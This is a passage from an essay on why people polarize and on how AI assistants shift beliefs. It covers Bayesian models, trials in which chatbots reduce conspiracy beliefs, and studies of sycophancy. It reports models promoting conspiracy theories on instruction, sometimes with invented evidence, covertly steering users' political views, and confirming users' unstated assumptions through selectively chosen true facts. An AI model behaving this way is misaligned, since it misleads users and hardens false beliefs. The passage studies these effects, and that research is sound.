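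Their real-world example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. In the 1970s Allen Steere identified Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that antibiotics can usually cure. By the 1990s he was getting death threats from patients because he had begun to argue that doctors were diagnosing it too freely and prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics to people who didn't need them. Some physicians say the infection can persist and needs long treatment. Most disagree, citing randomized trials in which long treatment brought no benefit. Both sides want to help the patients and can read the same articles, but each regards the other as incompetent or compromised.

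When people in the model consider several questions and trust each other based on how much they agree overall, their answers to unrelated questions become strongly correlated. Someone who disagrees with a neighbor about climate change discounts what that neighbor reports about marijuana, and so learns about marijuana mostly from people who agree with them about climate change. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on a task if they thought that person's politics differed from theirs.

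This seems a better account of the odd bundles than Danenberg's, but it is less clearly an account of rational people. O'Connor and Weatherall call the rule of trusting those who agree with you justifiable, but don't claim that it is rational. The rule makes some sense, because people who trust their own judgment will take agreement as a sign of competence. But it seems hard to justify extending that trust to unrelated subjects, and Weatherall and O'Connor offer their model only to show how factions could form.

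### Predicting one's own change of mind

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) argues that standard Bayesian models miss a more basic feature of polarization, which is that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. He grants that two Bayesians can move apart on the same evidence, but says that neither could have predicted the direction of their own movement.

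A standard Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This is the *martingale property*. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates it with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. You think the two equally likely, so you give the next toss a 60% chance of heads. If it lands heads, your confidence that the coin is fair will drop to 41.7%. If it lands tails, it will rise to 62.5%. The average is

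0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 25% + 25% = 50%

which is where you started. If you expected to end up higher, you would already have reason to be more confident now. The same holds for Alice and Bob. An onlooker who knows that the studies will conflict can predict that the two will move apart, but they don't know what the studies will find, and a different result would have moved them differently.

People nevertheless seem able to predict how a social setting will change them. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no view on whether philosophers can properly distinguish statements that are true by meaning alone from statements that are true because of how the world is. Most Oxford students accepted this distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could predict how each choice would shape his opinion, even though choosing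 Oxford was no evidence about the question.

Dorst's political example is Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to acquire some. He is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims. He is therefore also 50% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people become either Republicans who accept both claims or Democrats who reject both. Suppose he thinks he has at least a 40% chance of becoming 70% sure that both are true, and at least a 40% chance of becoming 70% sure that both are false. Then he should expect his later confidence that the claims are either both true or both false to average at least 0.8 × 70% = 56%. That is more than his current 50%, so he has violated the martingale property.

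One reply is that Nathan shouldn't have treated the issues as unrelated. If Republicans are right about abortion, they may be a little more likely to be right about guns, in which case he should start above 50%. Dorst answers with a more general argument. Nathan expects his later opinions on the two issues to go together, and he doesn't expect to find the issues less positively linked than he does now, but no standard Bayesian can satisfy both of these premises.

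But the premise about the link assumes more than it seems to. Dorst measures the link by covariance, P(A and G) − P(A) × P(G), which can shrink because a person becomes surer of the answers. Suppose Nathan starts by giving 40% to both claims being true, 40% to both being false and 10% to each mixed case. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Later he gives 70% to both being true and 10% to each of the other three cases. The covariance is now 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06, but he is still 80% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. If he was equally likely to end up giving 70% to both being false and 10% to each of the other cases, his beliefs satisfied the martingale property throughout. So the objection depends on whether people without political opinions think such issues are unrelated. Many probably do, and a survey could check.

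Another reply is that people do violate the martingale property and are therefore irrational. On this view, a student who knows that Oxford will supply mostly one side's arguments ought to allow for that. Dorst concedes there is a case for this view, at least if the standard Bayesian rules are the right ones.

### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Dorst's alternative still requires that learning be expected to improve a person's accuracy and decisions, but it drops the assumption that rational people can always be sure what the rational opinion is. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. He proves that the requirement implies the martingale property unless the evidence is ambiguous, in which case the property can fail.

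His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss determined whether she got a puzzle with a solution (heads) or one without (tails). If she finds "planet", she knows the puzzle has a solution. If she finds nothing, she may wonder whether she has missed an obvious word.

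Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. On the standard analysis, a failed search should always lower her confidence to 1/3, and her average confidence is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Dorst thinks she can also respond, imperfectly, to whether the letters look like a word. In his model a failed search should leave her at 1/3 if there is no word but at 2/3 if there is one:

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 7/12, or about 58%

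This way of updating is never less accurate than the standard one and is sometimes more accurate, but it moves her toward "heads" on average. Someone who gets solvable puzzles only when the coin lands tails will move toward "tails" instead.

Dorst tested this in an experiment. People whose puzzles were solvable if a coin landed heads ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, while those whose puzzles were solvable if it landed tails ended at 36.3%. The gap was much smaller among people who saw marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was also stronger in one direction but easy to interpret. This suggests that ambiguity matters, but it doesn't show that the participants were rational, since people who underreacted to a failed search would show the same pattern. Dorst also notes that the result shows only that he could predict how their confidence would shift, not that they could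 predict it themselves.

He thinks people respond to political evidence in the same way, looking for flaws when they read an unwelcome study. "When you find a flaw, it gives you clear evidence that undermines the study," he told MIT News. If they find none, they can't be sure whether the study is sound or they missed something. People who look for flaws mainly in the other side's studies will therefore drift toward their own side, even if each search is a sensible way to learn.

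A standard Bayesian would answer that finding no word is itself a plain fact, which Haley can take into account. Another difficulty is that 2/3 is the right level of confidence in Dorst's model only when a word exists. If Haley noticed that she was 2/3 confident, and knew she was reasoning well, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst replies, plausibly for a single word puzzle, that she can know how confident she is and still doubt whether she should be that confident.

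It is less plausible for a long series, which large political shifts would require. Dorst proves that Haley can start out 50% confident that more than half of a long run of fair coins landed heads, yet predict that she will become almost certain of it. To prove this, he has to let her forget each puzzle after solving it and require only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the questions she cares about. Even then, Haley expects at the outset that the whole series will make her less accurate. She knows the coins are fair and how the puzzles will shift her confidence, so it is hard to see why she shouldn't correct for the shift. Dorst acknowledges that some readers will refuse to call this fully rational.

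### Telling motivated reasoning from rational divergence

Many psychologists would explain all this more simply as *motivated reasoning*, in which people judge evidence partly by whether they want its conclusion to be true. Tversky's suggestion to Aumann about unpleasant information fits this explanation.

The two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart by watching people. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, gives an example in which rational people seem to show confirmation bias because careful reading takes effort. Two people each win 1 unit if they correctly guess whether A or B is true. One starts 70% confident in A and the other 30%. They receive a report with an easy part, which is right 60% of the time and favors A, and a difficult part, which is right 80% of the time and favors B. Reading the difficult part costs 0.1 units. After the easy part, their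 confidence in A is 78% and 39%. The first person is unlikely to change their guess, so reading on isn't worth 0.1 units to them. The second reads on and drops to 14%. The gap between them has grown from 40 points to 64. The first person has become surer of A even though the report favors B on balance, and reading all of it would have lowered their confidence to 47%.

Dorst points out that people interpret evidence in line with their existing beliefs mostly when the evidence is mixed or complex, and often stop doing so when it becomes easier to interpret. This pattern fits his theory, but it fits motivated reasoning equally well, because unclear evidence leaves more room for wishful interpretation.

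A more informative experiment would keep a study's source and method the same and randomly reverse the result shown to participants. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people discount a distrusted source whichever way its evidence points, whereas a motivated reasoner would accept a welcome result from the same source. Even this wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because a surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study, just as an apparent gain of 20 kilograms overnight is a good reason to doubt a bathroom scale.

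Researchers could instead change what people want without changing their evidence, for example by paying some participants if a claim turns out to be true. The payment isn't evidence for the claim, so any effect on belief would point to motivated reasoning. Researchers could also ask people whether conservatives are right about each of several issues, and whether they are right about all of them together. If the camps permanently diverged on each issue and on the combination, Danenberg's results would rule out Bayesian learning from shared evidence as the explanation.

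The most direct way to distinguish rational divergence from motivated reasoning is to question people before they see a result. Researchers would ask how likely each possible finding is if the claim is true and if it is false, which gives them each person's likelihood ratio. People who diverge rationally will then update as their earlier answers imply, even if in opposite directions. Motivated reasoners will call a method sound beforehand and find fault with it once it produces a result they dislike. Lord and colleagues showed students each study's result before its method, so we can't know how those students would have judged the method without knowing the result.

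## The case that AI dialogue corrects false beliefs

Background beliefs and motivated reasoning help explain why evidence fails to settle political disputes. Another explanation may be that many people have never heard an answer to their own arguments. For example, a man might think the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001, mainly because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A documentary about the hijackers won't help him. Someone would have to explain that steel loses about half its strength well below its melting point, so the towers could collapse without any of it melting. Most of his friends don't know this, and engineers rarely have time to answer his objections.

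An AI assistant has time for a long conversation, and it usually has the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand made the best-known case that such conversations can correct false beliefs in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They chose conspiracy theories as their test because many psychologists regarded them as nearly immune to evidence. On the usual account, people adopt such theories to feel in control or special, and refuting the theory doesn't address that need. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that the refutations had been too generic. Committed believers often know the details better than the skeptics who argue with them, and different believers rely on different details.

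They seem to be right that people's reasons vary. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, collected the reasons of 112 Americans who discussed the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians with other groups. Of the claims they offered in its support, 60% were each made by only one person, so no leaflet could answer them all.

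### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis covered 2,190 people who rated their theory at least 50.

The treatment group then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model received each person's theory, reasons and rating, along with instructions to argue persuasively against the theory. The control group had a similar conversation about an unrelated topic (the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs). Afterwards everyone rated the same sentence again.

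In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. People who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever happens in between, but the control group's 1% fall indicates that this explains little of the drop in the treatment group.

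The drop of about 20% is in the average strength of belief, not the number of believers. Someone who starts at 80 and loses a fifth ends at 64, and still thinks the theory more likely true than false. If we read the ratings as probabilities, that person's odds that the theory is true fell from 4 to about 1.8. The whole conversation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.44, which is fairly modest evidence against the theory. But people varied a lot around the average. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

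The change also lasted. Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no measurable return toward the original belief. Even when they assumed that the 14% who didn't respond to the follow-up had fully returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

The conversations also reduced belief in politically charged theories. They lowered belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points more than the control conversations did, and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8 points more. Belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. It fell more among people who trusted institutions and AI, as the Bayesian models would suggest, but the effect was still around 10 points among people with minimal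 trust in AI.

A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims from a set of example conversations and rated 127 (99.2%) true and one misleading. This was a small sample from a very large number of conversations. The fact-checker also judged each claim separately, which can't show whether the AI left out something important.

A few participants (1.2%) named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall on average, but the margin of error ran from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52, so we learn almost nothing about whether the same AI would talk people out of true theories.

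### Prejudice, breaking news and economics

Rabb and colleagues tried the method on more deeply rooted beliefs. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. One group discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. Another group talked to the model about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

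The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the chat about working from home (a 16% drop) and by 9.3 points relative to the bare statement (12%). The second comparison helps address a worry about all these experiments, that people lower their ratings because they can tell what the researchers want. If that were the explanation, the statement should have worked nearly as well as the conversation.

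About five weeks later, only half of this effect remained. Among people who had discussed their theory with the AI, average belief had fallen from 82 to 67 and then risen only to 70. The gap narrowed mainly because belief in the control group had drifted down in the meantime. Even so, this follow-up result is less impressive than the one from 2024.

The conversation had no average effect on how favorably people felt about Jews. Among the 266 who began with an unfavorable view, ratings rose by about 7 points out of 100 relative to the control group. So correcting a false belief about a group sometimes reduces hostility toward it, but only among people who were already hostile. We can't assume the same for dislike of a political party.

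Old conspiracy theories are easier to argue against because people have spent years writing rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tests AI conversations on theories so new that few rebuttals existed, about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in these theories as well. Two months after the first attempt, people who had discussed it with the AI were also less inclined to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt. In the Kirk case, more was known early on about the shooter and his motives, and the AI relied heavily on that information.

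*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that AI conversations can also reduce doubts about climate change and vaccines. For climate change, this approach differs from telling everyone that 97% of climate scientists agree. A person who distrusts climate scientists may have a specific reason for doubting the temperature record. An assistant can address that reason without first asking the person to trust the scientists, though the person then has to trust the assistant.

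DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much that trust matters in an experiment on economic policy, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They picked six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and mixed them so that the mistakes wouldn't all belong to one party. Of the 2,414 Americans in their initial pool, 93% held at least one. Each of the 2,144 people in the final sample discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful.

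Among people who went straight into the conversation, belief strength fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. For some of them, the warning included true details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats saw a photograph of him with President Trump and read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

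After this stronger warning, belief fell by only 0.86, so the warning reduced the effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, that named no side, made no detectable difference.

ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so this is close to a direct test of whether background beliefs change how much weight people give to evidence. When DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what people thought of the source, its arguments lost about a quarter of their persuasive effect. Most of the effect remained, which suggests that distrust is a smaller obstacle than models in which it reverses the meaning of evidence would predict. But a one-paragraph warning probably has less effect than years of hearing that AI companies are on the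 other side politically.

People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. I would expect much the same from a careful person who has just learned that an adviser may be biased, so we can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right.

### Facts or manner

The 2024 conversations combined facts with patience, fluency and good manners, any of which might have changed people's minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. They told some people that the AI would try to persuade them and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other groups, they told the AI to inform rather than persuade, cut its replies by about half, or replaced the dialogue with a single message that answered the person's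 stated reasons.

None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In that group, it still said the theory was false but didn't explain why. When Costello and colleagues had language models rate the conversations, bigger drops in belief were associated with factual argument, but not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

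Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, this is good evidence that the facts matter, but weaker evidence that the AI's manner doesn't. Calling the conversation a debate changed what participants expected but didn't make the AI hostile, so even this group probably talked to a fairly polite chatbot. A fairer test of manner would need a rude chatbot.

The amount of information also seems to matter. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others, across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues and researched them beforehand. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. This can be reconciled with the result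 for half-length replies, because the AI's replies in the 2024 conspiracy experiments often ran to hundreds of words, and half of that is still more than most people type in a chat.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot made the same political claims in several styles, one of which used reflective questions to get people to persuade themselves. People shifted by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the opposing argument whichever style the chatbot used, contrary to what the researchers expected from decades of research on persuasion.

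Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect of framing in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 Americans whether the country should spend more or less on defense. Three chatbots gave the same budget facts, but one framed them in favor of cuts (for example, by mentioning what the money could do for schools and health care), one in favor of increases, and one neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. However, a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases. Some of those who resisted hardened their original position.

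The study was small, and its results exclude 178 of the 514 participants, mostly because they didn't finish. Still, it makes sense that framing matters more here than in the conspiracy experiments, because how much to spend on defense depends partly on what a person cares about and can't be settled by facts about the budget alone.

The main evidence that manner beats facts comes from arguments between humans. On Change My View, a forum on the website Reddit, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a badge called a delta to replies that change their mind. Freeborn and colleagues analyzed debates from a collection of 3,051 posts. They used a language model to label the strategies in each reply and then estimated how well each strategy predicted a delta. These are the five with statistically significant results:

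| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

A positive number means the strategy was associated with a higher chance of a delta, and a negative number means a lower chance. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that challenging someone directly brings up the background beliefs the two people disagree on. Conceding a point may first bring those beliefs closer, so that later evidence means the same thing to both people.

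This is plausible, but the data are only correlations. People may make concessions to opponents who are already wavering and give more evidence to stubborn ones. The label for logic and evidence also covers replies that mention evidence without using it well, and humans did little to check the labels. The debaters were also human, so they could use only the facts they knew or could find.

The Reddit result and the experiments can both be right. Strangers on the internet vary widely in how considerate they are, so consideration can explain much of why some conversations change people's minds and others don't. AI assistants are nearly always considerate and vary much more in what they say, so the facts they present would explain most of the difference in their case.

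Thinking that the source is a machine may also help. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought an AI had written it. But this can't be essential. Rabb and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

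### The same skill in the service of falsehoods

If people respond to what look like relevant facts, an AI should also be able to talk them into false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true. The researchers then told the AI to argue either for the theory or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100:

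| AI model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

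On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage unless someone designed the AI to favor it. In the first experiment, people also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. The standard GPT-4o followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards rarely stopped it.

When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Large changes in belief were also more common when the AI argued against the theory. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. GPT-5.2, another model in the study, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

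Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims reduced the harm by about two-thirds. In 15% of those conversations, the AI failed to make the case for the theory, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. When it did make the case, it was less convincing than without the instruction. But it still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false, using mostly true statements.

Suppose there are ten equally good studies on a claim. Five support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and five count against it, each with a ratio of 1/3, so together they cancel out. An AI that accurately describes only three of the favorable studies presents a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A user who started at 50% confidence in the claim and took these studies as a fair sample would end up at 96%. To correct for this, they would need to know how the AI picked the studies, and most users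 have no way to find out.

Chatbots can also persuade voters. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters who chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved toward her by almost four points. Harris supporters who talked to one that favored Trump moved toward him by more than two points.

Making an AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a bigger model.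 They worked by getting the models to include more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. The paper appeared in *Science* in December 2025, and LSE's accompanying summary, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, states that arguments containing more information tended to be less accurate.

This may happen because a model runs out of good evidence before it runs out of things to say. If so, the problem would be worst where the evidence is thin or the assigned position is wrong. The conspiracy experiments fit this explanation, because telling the AI to be accurate barely reduced its persuasiveness when it was arguing against a false theory. So an assistant can be both accurate and persuasive when the position it argues for is correct, but a company that trains one only to persuade will probably get one that makes more things up.

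### From experiments to ordinary use

In the experiments on correcting beliefs, researchers told the AI which belief to argue against, which nobody does for an assistant in ordinary use. *Just the Facts* comes a little closer to ordinary use, since the AI did well even when instructed only to inform. But it still received a belief that the researchers had already classified as a conspiracy theory, along with the person's written reasons for holding it.

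Most people who ask a political question, such as whether immigration raises crime, don't also explain what they already believe and why. The assistant has to work out whether they are mistaken, and on many such questions the evidence is mixed. The experiments show that an AI can argue someone out of a false belief once somebody has identified it, but not that the AI can tell which of its users' political beliefs are false.

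People also have to want to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. The participants in these studies were paid to take part, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged in 2024 that many entrenched believers are unlikely to seek out such a chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks in the summer of 2026. For eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. A second group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. A control group got no persuasion.

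A single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a slight shift from the covert argument, of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

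The covert version failed partly because it had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did get the message moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The message was typically a passing remark of about 54 words while someone was planning a budget, which is much weaker than a sustained argument.

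Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Tadepalli (2026) argues similarly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies haven't turned up in the real world. If so, the same experiments also overstate how many false beliefs assistants will correct, since an assistant can't do much about a belief that never comes up.

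The comparison is less discouraging for people who ask whether a claim is true, such as one about vaccines, because they have started a conversation much more like the open one than the covert one. Such conversations are a small part of assistant use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, six weeks before the US midterm elections, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% were about elections or voting. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

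## The case that assistants confirm the assumptions users bring

People often ask assistants questions that contain assumptions that need checking. Someone who asks why the police are hiding the rise in burglaries assumes that burglaries rose and that the police are hiding it. An assistant that answers the question as asked will supply details and leave both assumptions unchallenged. People who worry about sycophancy expect this to happen to users of every political view.

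### What an assistant can agree with

Suppose a city's police record 10% fewer burglaries than a year earlier. One resident thinks crime is out of control and says the number fell only because victims have given up calling the police. Another thinks the new mayor's policies are working and takes the drop as proof. Each asks an assistant whether they are right.

The assistant can endorse a resident's conclusion by saying that crime is or isn't out of control. It can endorse the resident's facts by confirming the 10% fall or going along with a wrong figure. Or it can endorse the resident's view of what the facts would show, meaning how likely they would be if burglary were rising or falling, and the background belief behind those likelihoods. The first resident believes that victims have stopped reporting burglaries, so fewer reports are about as likely whether burglary is rising or falling.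 The second believes that victims report as often as ever, so fewer reports are much more likely if burglary has fallen.

Endorsing a user's view of what the facts would show is the hardest of these to notice. When an assistant says "you're right about crime", it visibly takes a side, and a user who knows that chatbots flatter people can discount it. If it gives a wrong figure, anyone can check it. But suppose the assistant tells the first resident that many burglaries go unreported, and the second that insurers usually want a police report, which keeps reporting fairly steady. Both statements can be true, and each resident's conclusion follows from the one they were given. The residents may never have put their assumptions into words, so neither notices that the assistant has agreed with them. Each also sees only one of the two conversations, so they can't compare the answers.

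Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate the pattern with two questions about intermittent fasting. One user suggests that science supports fasting, and the assistant answers that studies have found clear benefits for weight and metabolism. Another suggests that fasting is a fad, no more effective than ordinary dieting, and the assistant answers that studies comparing the two find no clear advantage. Both answers could be accurate, because fasting might work better than eating as usual but no better than another diet. The users disagree about which comparison matters, and the assistant adopts each user's choice without comment.

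Most tests of sycophancy would miss an assistant that accepts a user's unstated assumptions. Typically, a simulated user states a wrong answer and researchers check whether the AI goes along with it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, pointed out that such tests work only when the user states a belief outright and the correct answer is known. Their own test also measures whether a reply accepts the assumptions in the question. For example, one user asked how to become more fearless on a longboard after some bad falls and nearly getting hit by a car. A human adviser replied that fear is a good ally, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless. Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, eight AI models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies on average, compared with 60% for human advisers.

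Those requests were about relationships and personal troubles, and people usually accepted the framing too, presumably often because nothing was wrong with it. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, also found that when replies vary in style, even correct replies get a high framing score. So the 90% figure means that the models seldom questioned a premise, but it doesn't measure how often they should have.

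### Alice and Bob ask an assistant

The example of Alice and Bob, the two readers of the death-penalty studies, can show how much this kind of agreement matters. Jern and colleagues didn't model an assistant, so the following numbers extend their work and don't come from their paper.

Without an assistant, reading one study each way leaves them about 75 points apart. Each began 80% sure of what most experts believe. Now suppose that each tells an assistant what they think the experts believe before reading the studies, and it assures them so convincingly that they become certain. Each can then ignore half of the original table of probabilities:

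Alice: 0.8/0.2 × 0.25/0.09 = 4 × 2.78 = 11.1, which is a probability of 91.7%

Bob: 0.2/0.8 × 0.09/0.25 = 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, which is a probability of 8.3%

The gap is now about 83 points, though the assistant never mentioned deterrence. Other answers about the experts have quite different effects:

| What the assistant says about the experts | Alice | Bob | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.7% | 12.3% | 75 points |
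| Tells each of them that they are right | 91.7% | 8.3% | 83 points |
| Tells both that the chances are even | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Tells both that most experts doubt deterrence | 91.7% | 41.0% | 51 points |
| Tells both that most experts accept deterrence | 59.0% | 8.3% | 51 points |

If both people think the chances are even, the two studies cancel out and neither person changes their view. If the assistant convinces both of the same claim about the experts, their views shift in the same direction and the gap between them shrinks, by the same amount whether or not the claim is true.

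The extra 8 points grow with the evidence. Without an assistant, Alice can never get past 94%, however many evenly split studies she reads, because she allows for the chance that she is wrong about the experts. For the same reason, Bob can't fall below 6%. An assistant that removes those doubts also removes the limits, so ten evenly split studies would take Alice to 99.8% and Bob to 0.2%.

One of the two assurances must be false, since most experts can't both accept and doubt deterrence. But the assistant could also reassure Alice and Bob without saying anything false, by accurately quoting to Alice a few criminologists who reject deterrence and to Bob a few economists who believe in it. If that only halves their doubts about the experts, from 20% to 10%, they end at 90% and 10%.

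### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

An assistant can also confirm an assumption through its choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a user who has several hypotheses and tells a chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and report what happens in the world, while a sycophantic one produces evidence that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes this evidence for a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule.

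Batista and Griffiths prove that such conversations leave the average user's beliefs exactly where they were. Let p(h) be the user's prior for a hypothesis and p(d | h) the likelihood of evidence d. Users voice each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so the chance of receiving evidence d is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the hypotheses. That sum, p(d), is also what Bayes' rule divides by. The average posterior for any hypothesis is therefore

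Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

where both sums run over all the evidence the user might receive. The p(d) terms cancel, and the likelihoods add up to 1.

Suppose a claim is true, and reports support it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A hundred users start out 50% confident in the claim. An unbiased chatbot gives about 60 of them a supporting report, which raises their confidence to 60%, and gives the other 40 an opposing report, which lowers theirs to 40%. Average confidence rises to 52%. With a sycophantic chatbot, 50 users voice the claim and 30 of them get a supporting report, while the other 50 voice its opposite and 20 of them get a supporting report. In total, 50 users get a supporting report and 50 get an opposing one, so average confidence stays at 50%.

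Individual users, though, move away from 50%. Each report raises or lowers their confidence in the claim, which changes what they are likely to say next and so what they hear next. After enough rounds, nearly all of them are almost certain, and half of them are wrong. If they had all started at 70%, about 70% would end up sure that the claim is true and 30% sure that it is false, regardless of which is right.

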